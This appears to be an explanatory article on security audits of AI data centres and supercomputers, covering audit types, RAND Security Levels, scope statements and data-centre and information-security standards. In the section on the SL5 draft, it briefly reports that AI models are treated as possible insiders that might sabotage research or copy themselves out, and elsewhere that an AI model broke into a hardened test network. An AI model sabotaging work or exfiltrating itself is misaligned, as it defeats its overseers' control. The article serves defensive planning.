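# Security audits of data centres and supercomputers used for AI training and inference

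## What an AI computing facility contains and what an audit can show

An AI data centre is a building full of computers used mainly to train AI models or run them for users. Much of its design comes from supercomputing, also called high-performance computing (HPC), in which many linked machines work on one large job, traditionally a scientific one. A security audit of an AI data centre or supercomputer is a structured check of whether its safeguards against theft, sabotage and failure exist and work. People use the word "audit" for at least six different exercises, which different bodies run on different evidence. Anyone who reads an audit result needs to know which exercise produced it and have a rough picture of the machinery that the auditors did or did not examine.

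*Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, describes clusters of hundreds of thousands of AI chips and puts the investment behind a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Most sites are smaller. The worked examples here use an invented site with 10,000 accelerators (the chips, such as GPUs, that do most AI computation) in a rented hall. It has a staff of 40, one customer training a model and one public service answering questions. The operator runs the facility, a tenant rents capacity in it, and a model owner owns a model running there, though one organisation may be all three.

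### From raw data to an answer

A model is stored as a very long list of numbers called weights. Training means finding good values for those numbers, and inference means using the finished weights to answer a request.

At the example site, the training tenant copies in text, video, audio and PDF files through a data transfer node, a server for moving bulk data, and stores them in their original form. Software then converts them into tokens, the short numbered fragments that a model takes in. The tenant submits a training job to the scheduler, the program that assigns jobs to machines. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists two common schedulers: Slurm, which is widely used in supercomputing, and Kubernetes, which comes from cloud computing.

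Once the job starts, each accelerator takes a share of the data, makes predictions, and computes gradients, which are proposed changes to the weights that would make the errors smaller. The accelerators must keep combining their gradients into a common update, which requires very fast networks. Links such as Nvidia's NVLink connect accelerators within a rack, and InfiniBand or a fast form of Ethernet connects the racks. The weights, gradients and data in use are stored in high-bandwidth memory packaged with the chip.

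A large training run lasts weeks or months, and hardware breaks during that time. Guo and Tomlinson report that this happens daily, and sometimes hourly, at the densest sites. One dead server can halt the whole job, so the software frequently saves a checkpoint, a copy of the part-trained model, and the run can restart from the latest one after a failure. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) points out that a checkpoint is also a portable copy of the model. Anyone who can read the backups can therefore steal the model.

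When training ends, the model owner approves a final set of weights and copies it to the machines that serve users. A user's question arrives at an AI gateway, a server that tracks usage, filters content and routes the request to a suitable machine. Some services first fetch relevant documents from an outside source and add them to the question, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. The accelerators then produce the answer token by token, using the weights each time. Operators often have to log both the question and the answer.

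At two bytes per weight, a common format, a model with a trillion weights fills two terabytes. IAPS counts this size as a defence, because nobody can memorise such a file or read it out over the telephone, and transferring it covertly is hard. But by the time the public service opens, copies of the weights have existed in accelerator memory, a series of checkpoints, a store of finished models and the memory of the inference machines, as well as on the networks between them. An auditor who asks only where the final model file is kept covers just one of these places.

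The facility also depends on systems that users never see. Administrators control the machines through a management network, separate from the one that carries the computation. It connects to the baseboard management controllers (BMCs), small computers on the servers' motherboards. A BMC can restart a server, change its boot settings and install firmware regardless of what the operating system is doing, so a weakness in a BMC can undermine higher-level safeguards. Operational technology (OT) controls power, cooling, fire protection and doors.

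### NIST's four zones

*High-Performance Computing Security* (Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2024) divides the parts of a supercomputer into four zones by function. Guo and Tomlinson's July 2026 draft uses the same four zones for AI data centres.

| Zone | Parts found in a supercomputer | What an AI data centre adds |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Login nodes, data transfer nodes, web portals | The AI gateway; routes for outside data coming in and for models or data going out |
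| Management | Scheduler, identity and configuration systems, logs, monitoring, management network | Much heavier logging, threat detection and compliance checks |
| Computing | Compute nodes and the fast network between them | Dense accelerators with high-bandwidth memory; AI software libraries |
| Data storage | Parallel file systems, which spread data over many servers for speed; archives | Object storage for raw data; training sets, checkpoints and stored weights |

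Some components belong to more than one zone. Weights are in the storage zone while they are on disk and in the computing zone while they are in an accelerator's memory. A BMC is part of a server in the computing or storage zone, but it connects to the management zone. The switches of the fast network carry computing traffic, but administrators often control them from the management zone. Guo and Tomlinson also allow for an AI gateway inside the computing zone, for instance where AI agents call the model.

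The zones may not be isolated from each other. Guo and colleagues warn that, depending on configuration, an administrator's rights on one compute node may extend to every system in the HPC zones. They add that a rogue machine able to mount a file system has complete control of the data in it. The auditor therefore needs to check whether a barrier separates any two zones, since a diagram showing four separate zones is not evidence of one.

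Guo and Tomlinson also leave the site perimeter, the building, operational technology, the supply chain and the staff to a separate effort. Auditors could therefore cover all four zones at the example site without checking the cooling plant or who holds keys to the rented hall.

### How an AI data centre differs from a supercomputer

AI data centres resemble supercomputers closely enough that NIST built on its supercomputing work. Guo and colleagues also list AI training among the jobs that supercomputers run on their GPUs. A national centre that lends GPU time to AI researchers is therefore partly a supercomputing centre and partly an AI facility. Still, the differences between the two change where an auditor has to look.

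AI data centres have more accelerators per server, per rack and per site than other data centres, and these accelerators exchange enormous amounts of data. The Foundation for American Innovation observes that during training, most traffic moves between machines inside the building rather than in and out of it. Perimeter firewalls do not cover that internal traffic, and inspection devices have difficulty processing it fast enough. Supercomputers have a milder version of this problem. Their data transfer nodes often run without an ordinary firewall because it would slow them down.

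Storage also differs. Scientific users typically keep working data in a parallel file system, with directories and permissions for each user. AI data centres rely on object storage, which replaces files and directories with labelled objects and has two basic operations, PUT and GET. It costs little for its capacity and serves many readers at once. An auditor has no directory tree to inspect, and so must use the storage service's own access policies and keys to establish who can read a checkpoint.

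An inference service may accept requests from members of the public, whose text goes into the model, while users of a scientific supercomputer have accounts and usually an approved project. The service's gateway therefore has to limit the rate of requests and screen prompts and answers, which login nodes did not have to do. Data also come from more sources, including purchased or collected training sets, live streams, and documents that the service retrieves while answering.

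Most supercomputers already serve many projects and user communities at once, so AI data centres do not necessarily have more tenants, but the relation between the parties is different. Guo and Tomlinson describe a three-way "Trust Dilemma" in which users want their data kept private, model owners want their weights safe from sabotage, and the operator wants protection from the code tenants bring. At a university centre these parties are often colleagues, while at a commercial site they may be competitors sharing an accelerator. The Foundation for American Innovation confined its analysis to sites with one owner and one tenant, where this conflict hardly arises. The example site hosts two workloads and faces the full conflict.

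### Six exercises that go by the name of audit

| Exercise | Who commissions it | Evidence | What the result means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certification audit | The operator, from a certification body | Documents, interviews and sampled records, set against a published standard | The management system within the certificate's stated scope conformed to the standard |
| Assurance report | The operator, from an accounting firm, for its customers to read | The operator's description of its system, and the accountants' tests of its controls | A professional opinion, with any exceptions the tests turned up |
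| Security assessment | The operator, a customer or a government | Documents, interviews and tests, requirement by requirement | Each requirement is satisfied or "other than satisfied" |
| Penetration test | Usually the operator or the system's owner | Authorised attempts to break in | A list of weaknesses that the testers found, ideally with a severity for each |
| Regulator's inspection | The regulator, under a law | Records it can demand, site visits, interviews | The site met or breached its legal duties; orders or fines may follow |
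| Performance audit | A state audit office, by its own choice or at parliament's request | Budgets, contracts, project files, usage figures, interviews | Public money did or did not achieve its purpose at reasonable cost |

Operators most often have certification audits and assurance reports as evidence of their security. The usual examples are certification to ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard for managing information security, and SOC 2, an American format for assurance reports. Both rely on controls, which are specific safeguards that an auditor can check. The Foundation for American Innovation judges both effective in the settings they were written for, but finds that neither was designed for AI training. An operator may therefore hold a valid certificate even though no one has examined its accelerators and checkpoints.

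Of the six, security assessment has the most fully documented method. *Assessing Security Requirements for Controlled Unclassified Information* (Ross and Pillitteri, 2024) sets out NIST's procedure for assessing contractors that hold sensitive US government data. Assessors examine documents and settings, interview staff, and test mechanisms by running them and comparing the actual results with the expected ones. One requirement, for example, is that only named people or roles hold administrator accounts. To check this at the example site, an assessor would read the policy, pull the system's own list of such accounts, ask the administrators how they use them, and then test whether the restriction works.

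Under this method, a finding of "other than satisfied" can mean either that the safeguard failed or that the assessor could not get enough information to decide. Ross and Pillitteri also allow system developers, owners and in-house security staff to do the work, so an "assessment" is not necessarily independent.

NIST does not want assessors to treat the verdicts as an end in themselves, even though they look binary. The draft of NIST's *Assessing Security and Privacy Controls in Information Systems and Organizations* (2021), on which Ross and Pillitteri's procedures are based, carried a notice that assessments are "not about checklists, simple pass/fail results". In the final version, NIST asks assessors to verify that a control is in place, meets its stated objective and achieves the desired outcome. A control can be in place without achieving that outcome. For example, a firewall rule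 meant to isolate the management network may exist and match the design exactly, while a forgotten cable bypasses it.

*CHECK penetration testing*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), defines a penetration test as an attempt to breach some or all of a system's security with an adversary's tools and techniques. Under the CHECK scheme, the NCSC approves companies to test government departments, public bodies and critical infrastructure. The NCSC does not order the tests; the customer contracts with the testing company, according to NCSC's *Assured CHECK Scheme Buyer's Guide*. Jisc's *Penetration testing*, written for British universities and research bodies, advises them to fix obvious problems before paying for a test. It accepts in-house testing for internal purposes, but says that an outside standard that calls for a test will probably require a third party to do it.

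Testers' skills matter more in an AI data centre than in an office network. The Cyber Resilience Centre's *What is a penetration test?* (2023) tells buyers to declare uncommon network protocols and bespoke hardware when they invite bids, and an AI data centre has a lot of both. A team that knows only web servers will test the gateway but not the fast network. Adversary simulation, or red teaming, is a broader exercise that also tests the defenders. According to NCSC's *Adversary simulation*, it tests an organisation's ability to prevent, detect and respond to attacks.

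The operator does not choose what the other two exercises examine. A regulator checks legal duties, some of which may have little to do with the theft of weights. A state audit office checks whether a public body spent its money economically and achieved what it set out to do. Its report on a national supercomputer may cover procurement, delays and idle capacity without mentioning access controls. Such a report is a legitimate audit of the centre, but it is a security audit only if the auditors made security one of their questions.

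In the first two exercises in the table, and usually in a penetration test, the audited party chooses and pays its examiner. Regulators and state auditors are more independent because the audited party does neither, though they may know less about accelerators than a hired specialist does.

### What a clean result can show

Each of these exercises provides evidence about the controls it covered, as they were at the time, but none can prove that a site is secure.

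An audit that checks only a sample of servers can miss tampering. Suppose the example site has eight accelerators per server, and so 1,250 servers, and an intruder has altered the firmware on five of them. If an auditor picks 100 servers at random and checks each one perfectly, there is about a 66 per cent chance that the sample will contain none of the five and the auditor will report no tampering. Reducing that chance to 5 per cent would require checking about 560 servers, nearly half of the total. These figures are optimistic, because they assume that the check never misses an altered server and that the altered firmware is within the audit's scope.

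Audit results also go out of date. Guo and Tomlinson describe traditional auditing as "point-in-time snapshots", which fit poorly with a facility where models, data and software change constantly; they would add automated logging wherever anyone accesses the data. Attackers' capabilities change too. On 1 December 2026, NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* told all organisations that progress in frontier AI had changed their risk calculus. *An AI model hacked a hardened test network*, from the security firm fromIT, reports as background to this warning that an AI model broke into a hardened British test network on every run. It also reports the NCSC's view that a risk analysis from 2025 or earlier is probably out of date. ISO/IEC 27001 certificates normally run for three years, so one issued in 2025 is still valid, but it rests on a risk analysis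 of that age unless the operator has redone the work since.

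## Deciding what the audit covers and which attackers it assumes

Before testing starts, whoever commissions an audit must decide what it will cover and how strong an attacker the site should withstand. *Data Centre Security*, a pair of short guides that Britain's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA) wrote with the NCSC, gives the usual order of work: identify the assets and the threats to them, assess the risks, choose protective measures, implement them, and review them periodically. An audit of a shared site must also record which organisation is responsible for each safeguard.

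### Assets and attackers' aims

At the example site, a landlord owns the building and supplies the hall, power, cooling, fire protection and guards. The operator owns the accelerators and runs the computing equipment in the hall. The tenant owns the model in training. The operator also runs the public service, using a finished model owned by another company, the model owner.

| Asset | Where it is | What an attacker could do |
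|---|---|---|
| The tenant's part-trained weights and checkpoints | Accelerator memory, object storage, backups | Steal the model, or corrupt it unnoticed |
| The model owner's finished weights | Model store, memory of the inference servers | Steal them, or swap in an altered copy |
| Training data and training code | Object storage, data transfer node | Copy or poison them |
| Users' questions and the answers | Gateway and its logs | Read or publish them |
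| Computing time | Scheduler, user accounts | Run other jobs at the operator's expense |
| Management network, BMCs, administrators' accounts | Connected to every server and switch | Take control of any asset above |
| Power, cooling, fire protection, door controls | The landlord's plant rooms and control systems | Stop both workloads, damage hardware, open the hall |

An operator that copies its asset list from a common security standard may miss the first two rows. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, one gap in those standards is that they do not define weights, checkpoints and training runs as critical data.

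Attackers may have any of four aims. One is theft, which does not always involve a break-in. In what Guo and Tomlinson call a distillation attack, someone sends many questions to a public service and trains a cheaper imitation on the answers.

Saboteurs want to make the model worse or prevent its completion. In the conference talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) argued that a country may still want to sabotage a rival's models when its own are just as good and it has no need to steal any. Each of two evenly matched rivals gains by slowing the other. Covert damage that makes a model underperform could also waste a great deal of computing before anyone noticed.

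Disruption is cruder than attacks on data. NPSA considers it less likely, but warns that an outage can have huge knock-on effects. An attacker can flood the gateway with requests that take a lot of compute to answer, or attack the power and cooling.

An attacker who misuses computing time need not be interested in AI. Someone with a stolen account can mine cryptocurrency or train a different model. At an assumed price of $2 per accelerator-hour, an intruder who secretly uses 1 per cent of the example site's capacity costs the site about $144,000 in a 30-day month.

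### The five Security Levels

The most widely used scale for attacker strength comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) by RAND, a US research organisation. Each of its five Security Levels, SL1 to SL5, corresponds to a class of operation that the site should be able to stop. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints the definitions of those classes unchanged.

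| Level | Attacker | A comparable operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with far fewer resources but real access |
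| SL4 | Leading state agencies, in their standard operations | 100 people with varied skills, a year, up to $10 million, plus state help such as legal cover |
| SL5 | The most capable states, in their top-priority operations | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion |

The middle column is only a guide, because RAND defines each class by what the operation can do. This matters more now than in 2024. Guo and Tomlinson write that AI lowers the barrier to entry for attackers and makes attacks cheaper. If one person with AI agents can do the work of ten experienced professionals, that person belongs in the SL3 row, whatever their budget. A commissioner who picked SL2 two years ago because only lone hackers seemed interested should reconsider.

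The definitions also leave some room for failure. An SL3 site "can likely thwart" its attackers, but RAND says only that an SL5 site "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" of its attackers. The risk grows with repeated attempts. If a site stops 95 per cent of operations of a given class, the chance that at least one of 20 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent.

RAND's 2024 work covered only the theft of weights, not the model's integrity or availability. An operator could therefore reach RAND's SL3 even if anyone could switch off its cooling plant. Strong protection against one kind of theft does not make up for a gap elsewhere, since an attacker may need only one route to the weights. For example, patching software promptly does not stop a bribed administrator from stealing them.

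*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) assumes the same attacker as the last row of the table. This attacker has the equivalent of 1,000 experts working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion per operation, with state infrastructure and access built up over decades. The paper is a first draft written for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that wants leading AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Its main case is a company close to fully automating its AI research. A hostile state would have strong reasons to acquire that capability or to prevent a rival from having it.

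The draft covers more than the 2024 report did. It addresses integrity and availability as well as secrecy, and the assets it aims to protect include research software and the models' inputs and outputs. It also treats AI models as possible insiders that might sabotage research or copy themselves out, though this version has no measures specific to that threat. Its building requirements depend on whether the owner is concerned only about the theft of weights and keys or also about other threats, such as sabotage. An audit brief that specifies "SL5" therefore also needs to state which document's definition it uses and what the attackers are assumed to want.

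### Choosing a level

A site that can hold off criminals can still fail against a state, partly because states have more money and partly because they can use more methods of attack. RAND lists 38 methods, eight of which are probably infeasible for criminals and insiders but feasible for states. An operator designing for SL3 has no reason to defend against those eight, and an auditor testing to SL3 has no reason to check for them.

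States also reuse their tools. Buying or developing an exploit for a newly found browser flaw might cost $500,000, but an agency that already has the exploit can use it in another attack for far less. RAND expects such agencies to hold many undisclosed flaws at a time, so it asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

Experts still disagree about how much of this is necessary. Those RAND consulted largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but were divided on the top levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

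Most sites have no need to aim that high. The levels describe what it takes to stop each class of attacker, but they don't specify which attackers a given site should stop. Cost and effort rise steeply from one level to the next. In 2024 RAND thought SL5 was not yet achievable. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) is more optimistic about purpose-built sites that only run finished models, and holds that proven technology is now enough to build them. Such a site has limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, which may suit national security or emergency response. A university centre with hundreds of outside users could hardly work that way. If a service runs a model whose weights anyone can download, guarding its own copy against theft achieves nothing, although its users' data and its computing time still need protection.

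Both models at the example site are assumed to be valuable but well behind the frontier, so the likely thieves are criminals, competitors and staff. The operator chooses SL3 for both sets of weights because SL2 would leave out insiders, whom RAND counts among the biggest risks for a site at that level. The management network also gets SL3, because an attacker could reach the weights through it.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues allow different levels for different assets, and offer a parallel scale for "algorithmic insights", meaning the methods and know-how behind a model. The operator and tenant choose level 2 of that scale for the training code. Neither scale covers outages, so the operator sets recovery targets for power and cooling failures. The public service must be back within four hours, and training must resume from a checkpoint no more than an hour old.

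Even this is a lot for 40 people. From SL2 upwards, RAND expects qualified security staff to be available at all times. Staffing one post around the clock means covering 168 hours a week, which takes about five people once leave is included. The operator will probably have to contract out some of that cover.

### Three parties with reasons to distrust each other

The levels mostly concern outside attackers, plus a few disloyal employees. In a shared AI data centre, users, model owners and the operator also have to guard against each other, a problem Guo and Tomlinson call the "Trust Dilemma".

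The chip maker NVIDIA is more specific about two of the dangers, warning that whoever administers the host machine could inspect or copy the model, and that a customer's workload could try to gain rights over the host. Guo and Tomlinson add the risks from sharing hardware with other tenants, including data leaks, jobs that use too much of the shared resources, and deliberate attacks through power or heat. NVIDIA promotes confidential computing, which protects data while a chip is processing them, as a remedy, but it has a commercial interest in doing so.

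The parties are not always easy to identify. Anthropic points out in a paper on confidential inference that a company that adapts an existing model using its own data may count as the model owner. The firm that built the original may still care who can copy the adapted model, so an auditor should ask who has rights in each set of weights.

The main practical difficulty for the audit is getting evidence. The model owner wants to see the operator's administrator logs, but those may also reveal what the training tenant is doing. The operator wants to inspect the tenant's jobs, but those contain the tenant's trade secrets. An auditor hired by one party will probably see only that party's records. The contracts can address this by letting an independent auditor see everyone's records and report conclusions without sharing the records.

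### How a safeguard gets lost

It is often more dangerous for each party to assume that another has checked security than for the parties to distrust each other, because distrust gives them a reason to check. NPSA's guide for owners makes the data centre's operator responsible for the security of the data hall. Its guide for customers makes the customer responsible for ensuring that the hall has sufficient controls, however secure the data centre is. Under these guides, both parties should check the hall, but neither will if each relies on the guide written for the other.

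Suppose a contractor who repaired servers at the example site leaves. The landlord runs the badge system and cancels badges when the operator asks. The operator closes the contractor's computer accounts but doesn't ask for the badge to be cancelled, because its staff believe the landlord clears out old badges every month. The tenant relies on a security certificate from each of them. A year later, the badge still opens the hall. All three could pass separate audits, because the landlord acted on every request, the operator closed every account and the tenant collected its suppliers' certificates.

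IAPS places weaknesses of this kind, where several vendors and providers share responsibility for defence, among the most urgent to fix. A simple remedy is a table that names who runs each safeguard and who checks it. In the badge example, the table would have shown that nobody was checking the safeguard.

| Safeguard | Who runs it | Who checks it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fence, guards, building entrance | Landlord | Operator, quarterly | Visitor log, site walk |
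| Hall badges | Operator approves, landlord issues and cancels | Operator, monthly | Badge list compared with current staff and contractors |
| Power, cooling, fire protection | Landlord | Operator, twice a year | Maintenance and failover records, list of remote connections |
| Management network, BMCs, firmware | Operator | Outside auditor, yearly | Network scan, firmware records, account list |
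| Separation of the two workloads | Operator | Outside auditor, yearly, for the tenant and model owner | Attempts to cross from one to the other |
| Checkpoints and training data | Operator runs the storage, tenant sets access rights | Tenant, monthly | The storage service's own list of who can read them |
| Finished weights | Operator | Model owner, monthly | Log of every read and copy |
| Users' questions and answers | Operator | Outside auditor, yearly | Retention settings, sample of access logs |
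| Vetting of people with access | Each employer | Operator, before granting access | Written confirmation for each person |

Anyone listed in the third column also needs the right to inspect. NPSA notes that a data centre may refuse to show customers its security arrangements for meet-me rooms, where telecoms carriers' cables connect to the site's own. NPSA advises customers to agree the necessary assurances during tendering, when they can still choose another provider.

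### A scope statement, and a narrower one

The scope statement turns these decisions into instructions for the auditor. For the example site it could read:

The audit covers the rented hall and the landlord's power, cooling, fire-protection and door-control systems that serve it. Within the hall, it covers all servers, accelerators, storage, backups and networks, including the management network, the baseboard management controllers and every remote connection to them. It also covers the training platform, the public inference service, and all landlord, operator and contractor staff with physical or administrative access. The auditor will assess the protection of model weights and of the systems that can reach them against Security Level 3 (RAND, 2024), and the protection of training code against level 2 of the scale for algorithmic insights. The auditor will use the operator's written targets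 to assess defences against sabotage, outages and misuse of computing time. The audit excludes the public electricity grid, as well as the tenant's offices and laptops, for which the tenant will supply separate evidence. It does not assess resistance to state attackers.

Excluding laptops limits the audit. Thiergart said in 2025 that researchers at AI companies sometimes still kept weights on their own machines. The scope statement therefore makes the tenant responsible for laptops.

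Now compare a shorter version:

The audit covers the operator's AI training and inference platform in the rented hall, and the operator's staff who support it. The platform consists of the access servers, compute nodes, high-speed network and customer storage.

The short scope does not list the management network, and it excludes the landlord's cooling plant because the plant does not belong to the operator's platform. These gaps are easy to miss without the asset list at hand. Suppose that all 1,250 BMCs share one password, and that the cooling controls accept remote logins from a maintenance firm without a second identity check. Both would be findings under the full scope, but the site can pass under the short one because the auditor has no mandate to look at either.

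Both faults would remain after the audit. An intruder with the shared password could install firmware on every server in the hall, which is why the Foundation for American Innovation calls the management systems a "blast radius multiplier". An intruder who got into the cooling controls could stop the training run and the public service at the same time.

An audit's scope may be narrow for a legitimate reason, such as a landlord who refuses access or a budget that covers only part of the site. The scope statement should then list what is excluded, why, and who will check it instead. To find undeclared omissions, the commissioner can check each asset on the asset list against the wording of the statement to see whether it is covered. This check works equally well on a supplier's certificate.

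## General security and data-centre standards

Once the scope is settled, most audits use a published standard as the list of what the site should have in place. At the example site, the landlord would probably offer a certificate showing that the facility meets a building standard, which mainly covers keeping the power and cooling running. The operator would offer evidence that it meets an information-security standard, which covers who can read, change or destroy data.

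### Standards for the building

EN 50600 is the European standard for data centres. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC based ISO/IEC 22237 on it, and the two standards still work in much the same way. The owner starts with a business risk analysis, scoring the probability and impact of each possible event from 1 to 4. An impact of 4 means the loss of a critical service or of life. The owner then picks an availability class for power, cooling and cabling. In Class 1, a single path supplies the computers, and Class 2 adds spare components on that path. Class 3 has several paths, so staff can repair one while the computers keep running. Class 4 also keeps them running through a fault, except during maintenance.

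The owner also gives each room protection classes, which cover dangers such as unauthorised access, fire and flooding. *ISO/IEC 22237 Data Center Standard*, a guide from the German certification company TÜV NORD, states that barriers must delay an intruder for longer than it takes to stop them. A hall would fail this test if the doors between the first alarm and the accelerators held for six minutes but the guards needed ten to arrive.

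Each part of these standards has its own edition. TÜV NORD's *EN 50600 Data Center Standard* (2025) lists the 2019 edition for general concepts, 2021 for security systems and 2016 for operations, with a new edition of the operations part forthcoming. In the international series, ISO/IEC 22237, Parts 1 to 4 and Part 6 are full standards. Part 5, on cabling, and Part 7, on operations, are still technical specifications, although ISO has sent its members a draft standard for Part 7. The security part, ISO's *Information technology — Data centre facilities and infrastructures — Part 6* (2024), is recent, so an older ISO/IEC 22237 certificate may be based only on Parts 1, 3 and 4. The scope of Part 1, ISO's *Information technology*, excludes the choice of computing equipment or software from the whole series.

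Neither standard specifies how auditors should judge a site, so each certifier makes its own interpretation, and TÜV NORD concludes that the certificates are hard to compare. It has an interest in saying this because it sells a criteria catalogue as the remedy, but actual certificates do differ. One that TÜV Informationstechnik (2024) issued for a German site states Availability Class 3 and Protection Classes 1 to 3, and is valid for two years. EPI's certification lasts three years, with surveillance audits in between, according to its *EN 50600 Site/Facilities Certification (DCCC)*. A 2026 certificate from TÜV NORD states Availability Class 3 but leaves the protection classes to a separate evaluation report, which a customer concerned about break-ins would need to request.

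TIA-942 is a data-centre standard from the Telecommunications Industry Association (TIA), an American trade body. The current edition, TIA-942-C, is *Telecommunications Infrastructure Standard for Data Centers* (2024). It rates sites from Rated-1 to Rated-4, on a scale similar to the availability classes. The rating also covers security, and TIA describes physical protection that increases with each level, from "limited" at Rated-1 to protection against "almost all physical events" at Rated-4. An audit against the previous edition covered more than 2,600 items, including fire suppression and security, according to a site manager quoted in the trade magazine Mission Critical.

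Only companies licensed by TIA may certify data centres against TIA-942. A design certificate shows that the drawings conform and lasts one year. A facilities certificate follows a site inspection and lasts three years, with surveillance audits after the first and second years. According to *Program provides certification to TIA's 942 data center standard* (Cabling Installation & Maintenance), the auditors list any faults, and the site gets its certificate once it has dealt with the major ones. So a certified site may still have minor faults. TIA (2026) has begun an addendum on AI, due in mid-2027, but its announced subjects are cabling, power and cooling, not security.

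The best-known labels are the four Tiers of the Uptime Institute, a company that reviews data centres. Tier I has dedicated power and cooling with a backup generator, and Tier II adds spare components. Tier III lets staff take any component out of service without stopping the computers. Tier IV also contains the effects of a failure before they reach the computers. The part of the standard that defines the Tiers dates from 2018, when the Uptime Institute clarified points such as on-site generation.

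Uptime Institute is the only body that certifies data centres against its Tiers. It reviews the drawings, then tests the finished building, ending with a deliberate power cut. Uptime Institute (2021) says that builders execute more than 85 per cent of designs incorrectly. It has a financial interest in this claim because it charges for the second inspection, but a certificate for drawings alone is still weak evidence of how the finished building will perform. Under Uptime Institute's *Award Terms and Conditions*, design certificates expire after two years. A certificate for the built facility lasts until the facility is modified, which could be soon in an AI hall if the operator adds power or cooling for denser accelerators. A third award, for how staff run the site, lasts one to three years depending on the grade.

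### Why an availability tier says little about theft

Uptime Institute's *Tier Myths and Misconceptions* states that the company's data-centre classification "does not prescribe security provisions", so a site advertised as "Tier IV" is not necessarily secure. A site can qualify as Tier IV without a reinforced fence or video surveillance, and its location does not affect its Tier. Uptime considers such matters important but leaves them to the owner's operating requirements.

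Spare equipment protects against breakdowns. A second cooling loop doesn't hinder someone copying model weights, who wants the servers to keep running. It may even help the thief slightly, because it adds another set of cooling controls to secure and more maintenance contractors to vet, and a Tier III design lets those contractors work while the hall is operating.

The Tier still matters for outages. A Tier II hall has to shut down for planned maintenance of critical equipment, and the shutdown might last longer than the four hours the example operator allows for restoring its public service. The training run could tolerate a planned stop more easily, because the operator can save a checkpoint first. But a Tier does not correspond to a percentage of uptime. The Uptime Institute dropped its figures for expected yearly downtime in 2009, after concluding that the way staff run a site can make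 a large difference whatever its design.

### ISO/IEC 27001 and the operator's own risk assessment

ISO/IEC 27001 sets requirements for an information security management system, which consists of the policies, roles, risk assessments and reviews through which an organisation runs its security. The current edition is from 2022, and ISO (2024) added a short amendment on climate change. The transition from the 2013 edition ended on 31 October 2025, according to *ISO 27001*, a guide from the compliance company Bright Defense. Certificates that cite the old edition should therefore no longer be accepted.

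Under ISO/IEC 27001, an organisation assesses its own risks, decides which controls it needs, and then compares its choice with the 93 controls in Annex A to check that it has not overlooked any it needs. It records the result in a Statement of Applicability, which lists the chosen controls and justifies leaving out any from the annex. A note in the standard, reproduced in ANSI's *ISO/IEC 27001:2013 & ISO/IEC 27001:2022 Comparison*, allows organisations to design their own controls or take them from any source. IsecT's *SecAware Custom Controls* (2025) concludes that the Annex A controls are "discretionary, not mandatory for certification".

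This flexibility is useful, but it makes the certificate only as good as the risk assessment behind it. Suppose the example operator treats checkpoints as temporary files, rates their theft as a minor risk and lets every storage administrator read them. The certification auditor checks that the operator followed its own method, that the Statement of Applicability agrees with the risk assessment, and that the chosen controls work. The operator could pass all three checks. A stricter operator might require two people to approve any bulk read of a checkpoint, and the auditor would test that rule too, but both operators could receive the same certificate. An auditor might challenge the first operator's risk rating, but only if they know what a checkpoint is.

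Certification bodies carry out these audits and make surveillance visits between full audits, normally every year. *Updated ISO/IEC 27006-1:2024 giving confidence in certification*, from CQI, a professional body for quality managers, describes the rules they must follow on impartiality, competence and minimum audit time. Accreditation bodies check the certifiers. Global Accreditation Cooperation has been the international authority over that system since 1 January 2026, according to BIPM's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated*. A company can sell certificates without accreditation, so it is worth checking whether a certifier is accredited.

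### SOC 2

American customers are more likely to ask for a SOC 2 report. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) devised the format, and only a licensed accounting firm may sign a report. TechTarget lists the five areas a report can cover: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Security is compulsory, and the operator chooses which of the others to include. The criteria date from 2017, and the AICPA revised the guidance for them in 2022.

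A Type 1 report gives an opinion on whether the controls were suitably designed on a given date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually three to twelve months. A Type 1 report is of little use for a site that changes as often as an AI data centre. Neither type has an expiry date, but customers generally want a period that ended within the past year.

Two lists towards the back of the report deserve as much attention as the opinion. The first names the suppliers whose controls the accountants did not examine. At the example site, this might be the landlord, which would leave the guards, badges and cooling unexamined. The second lists what the operator expects customers to do themselves. If it includes "restrict access to stored data", the operator's clean report is no evidence of who can read the training tenant's checkpoints.

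### NIST's catalogue and its shorter version for contractors

SP 800-53 is NIST's catalogue of security and privacy controls, with more than a thousand entries. NIST published the fifth revision in 2020 and has since made smaller updates, so an assessment should give the release number as well as the revision. A companion document, SP 800-53B, sets security control baselines of roughly 150 entries for low-impact systems, 290 for moderate-impact systems and 370 for high-impact systems.

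US agencies rate the harm that would follow from a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability, and the highest of the three ratings determines their baseline set of controls. If the example operator followed this method and judged the theft of weights severe, it would start from the long list of controls in the high baseline, even though it can tolerate a four-hour outage. It could then remove or adapt controls, but it would have to justify the changes. The main practical difference from ISO/IEC 27001 is that, under that standard, the operator builds the list from its own risk assessment.

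NIST does not issue certificates for SP 800-53. An assessor reports on each control, and a senior official decides whether to accept the remaining risk and let the system run. The catalogue does not fix how long that decision lasts. A private operator may use SP 800-53 voluntarily and assess itself, so a customer who sees "compliant with SP 800-53" on a website should ask who did the assessment and against which baseline.

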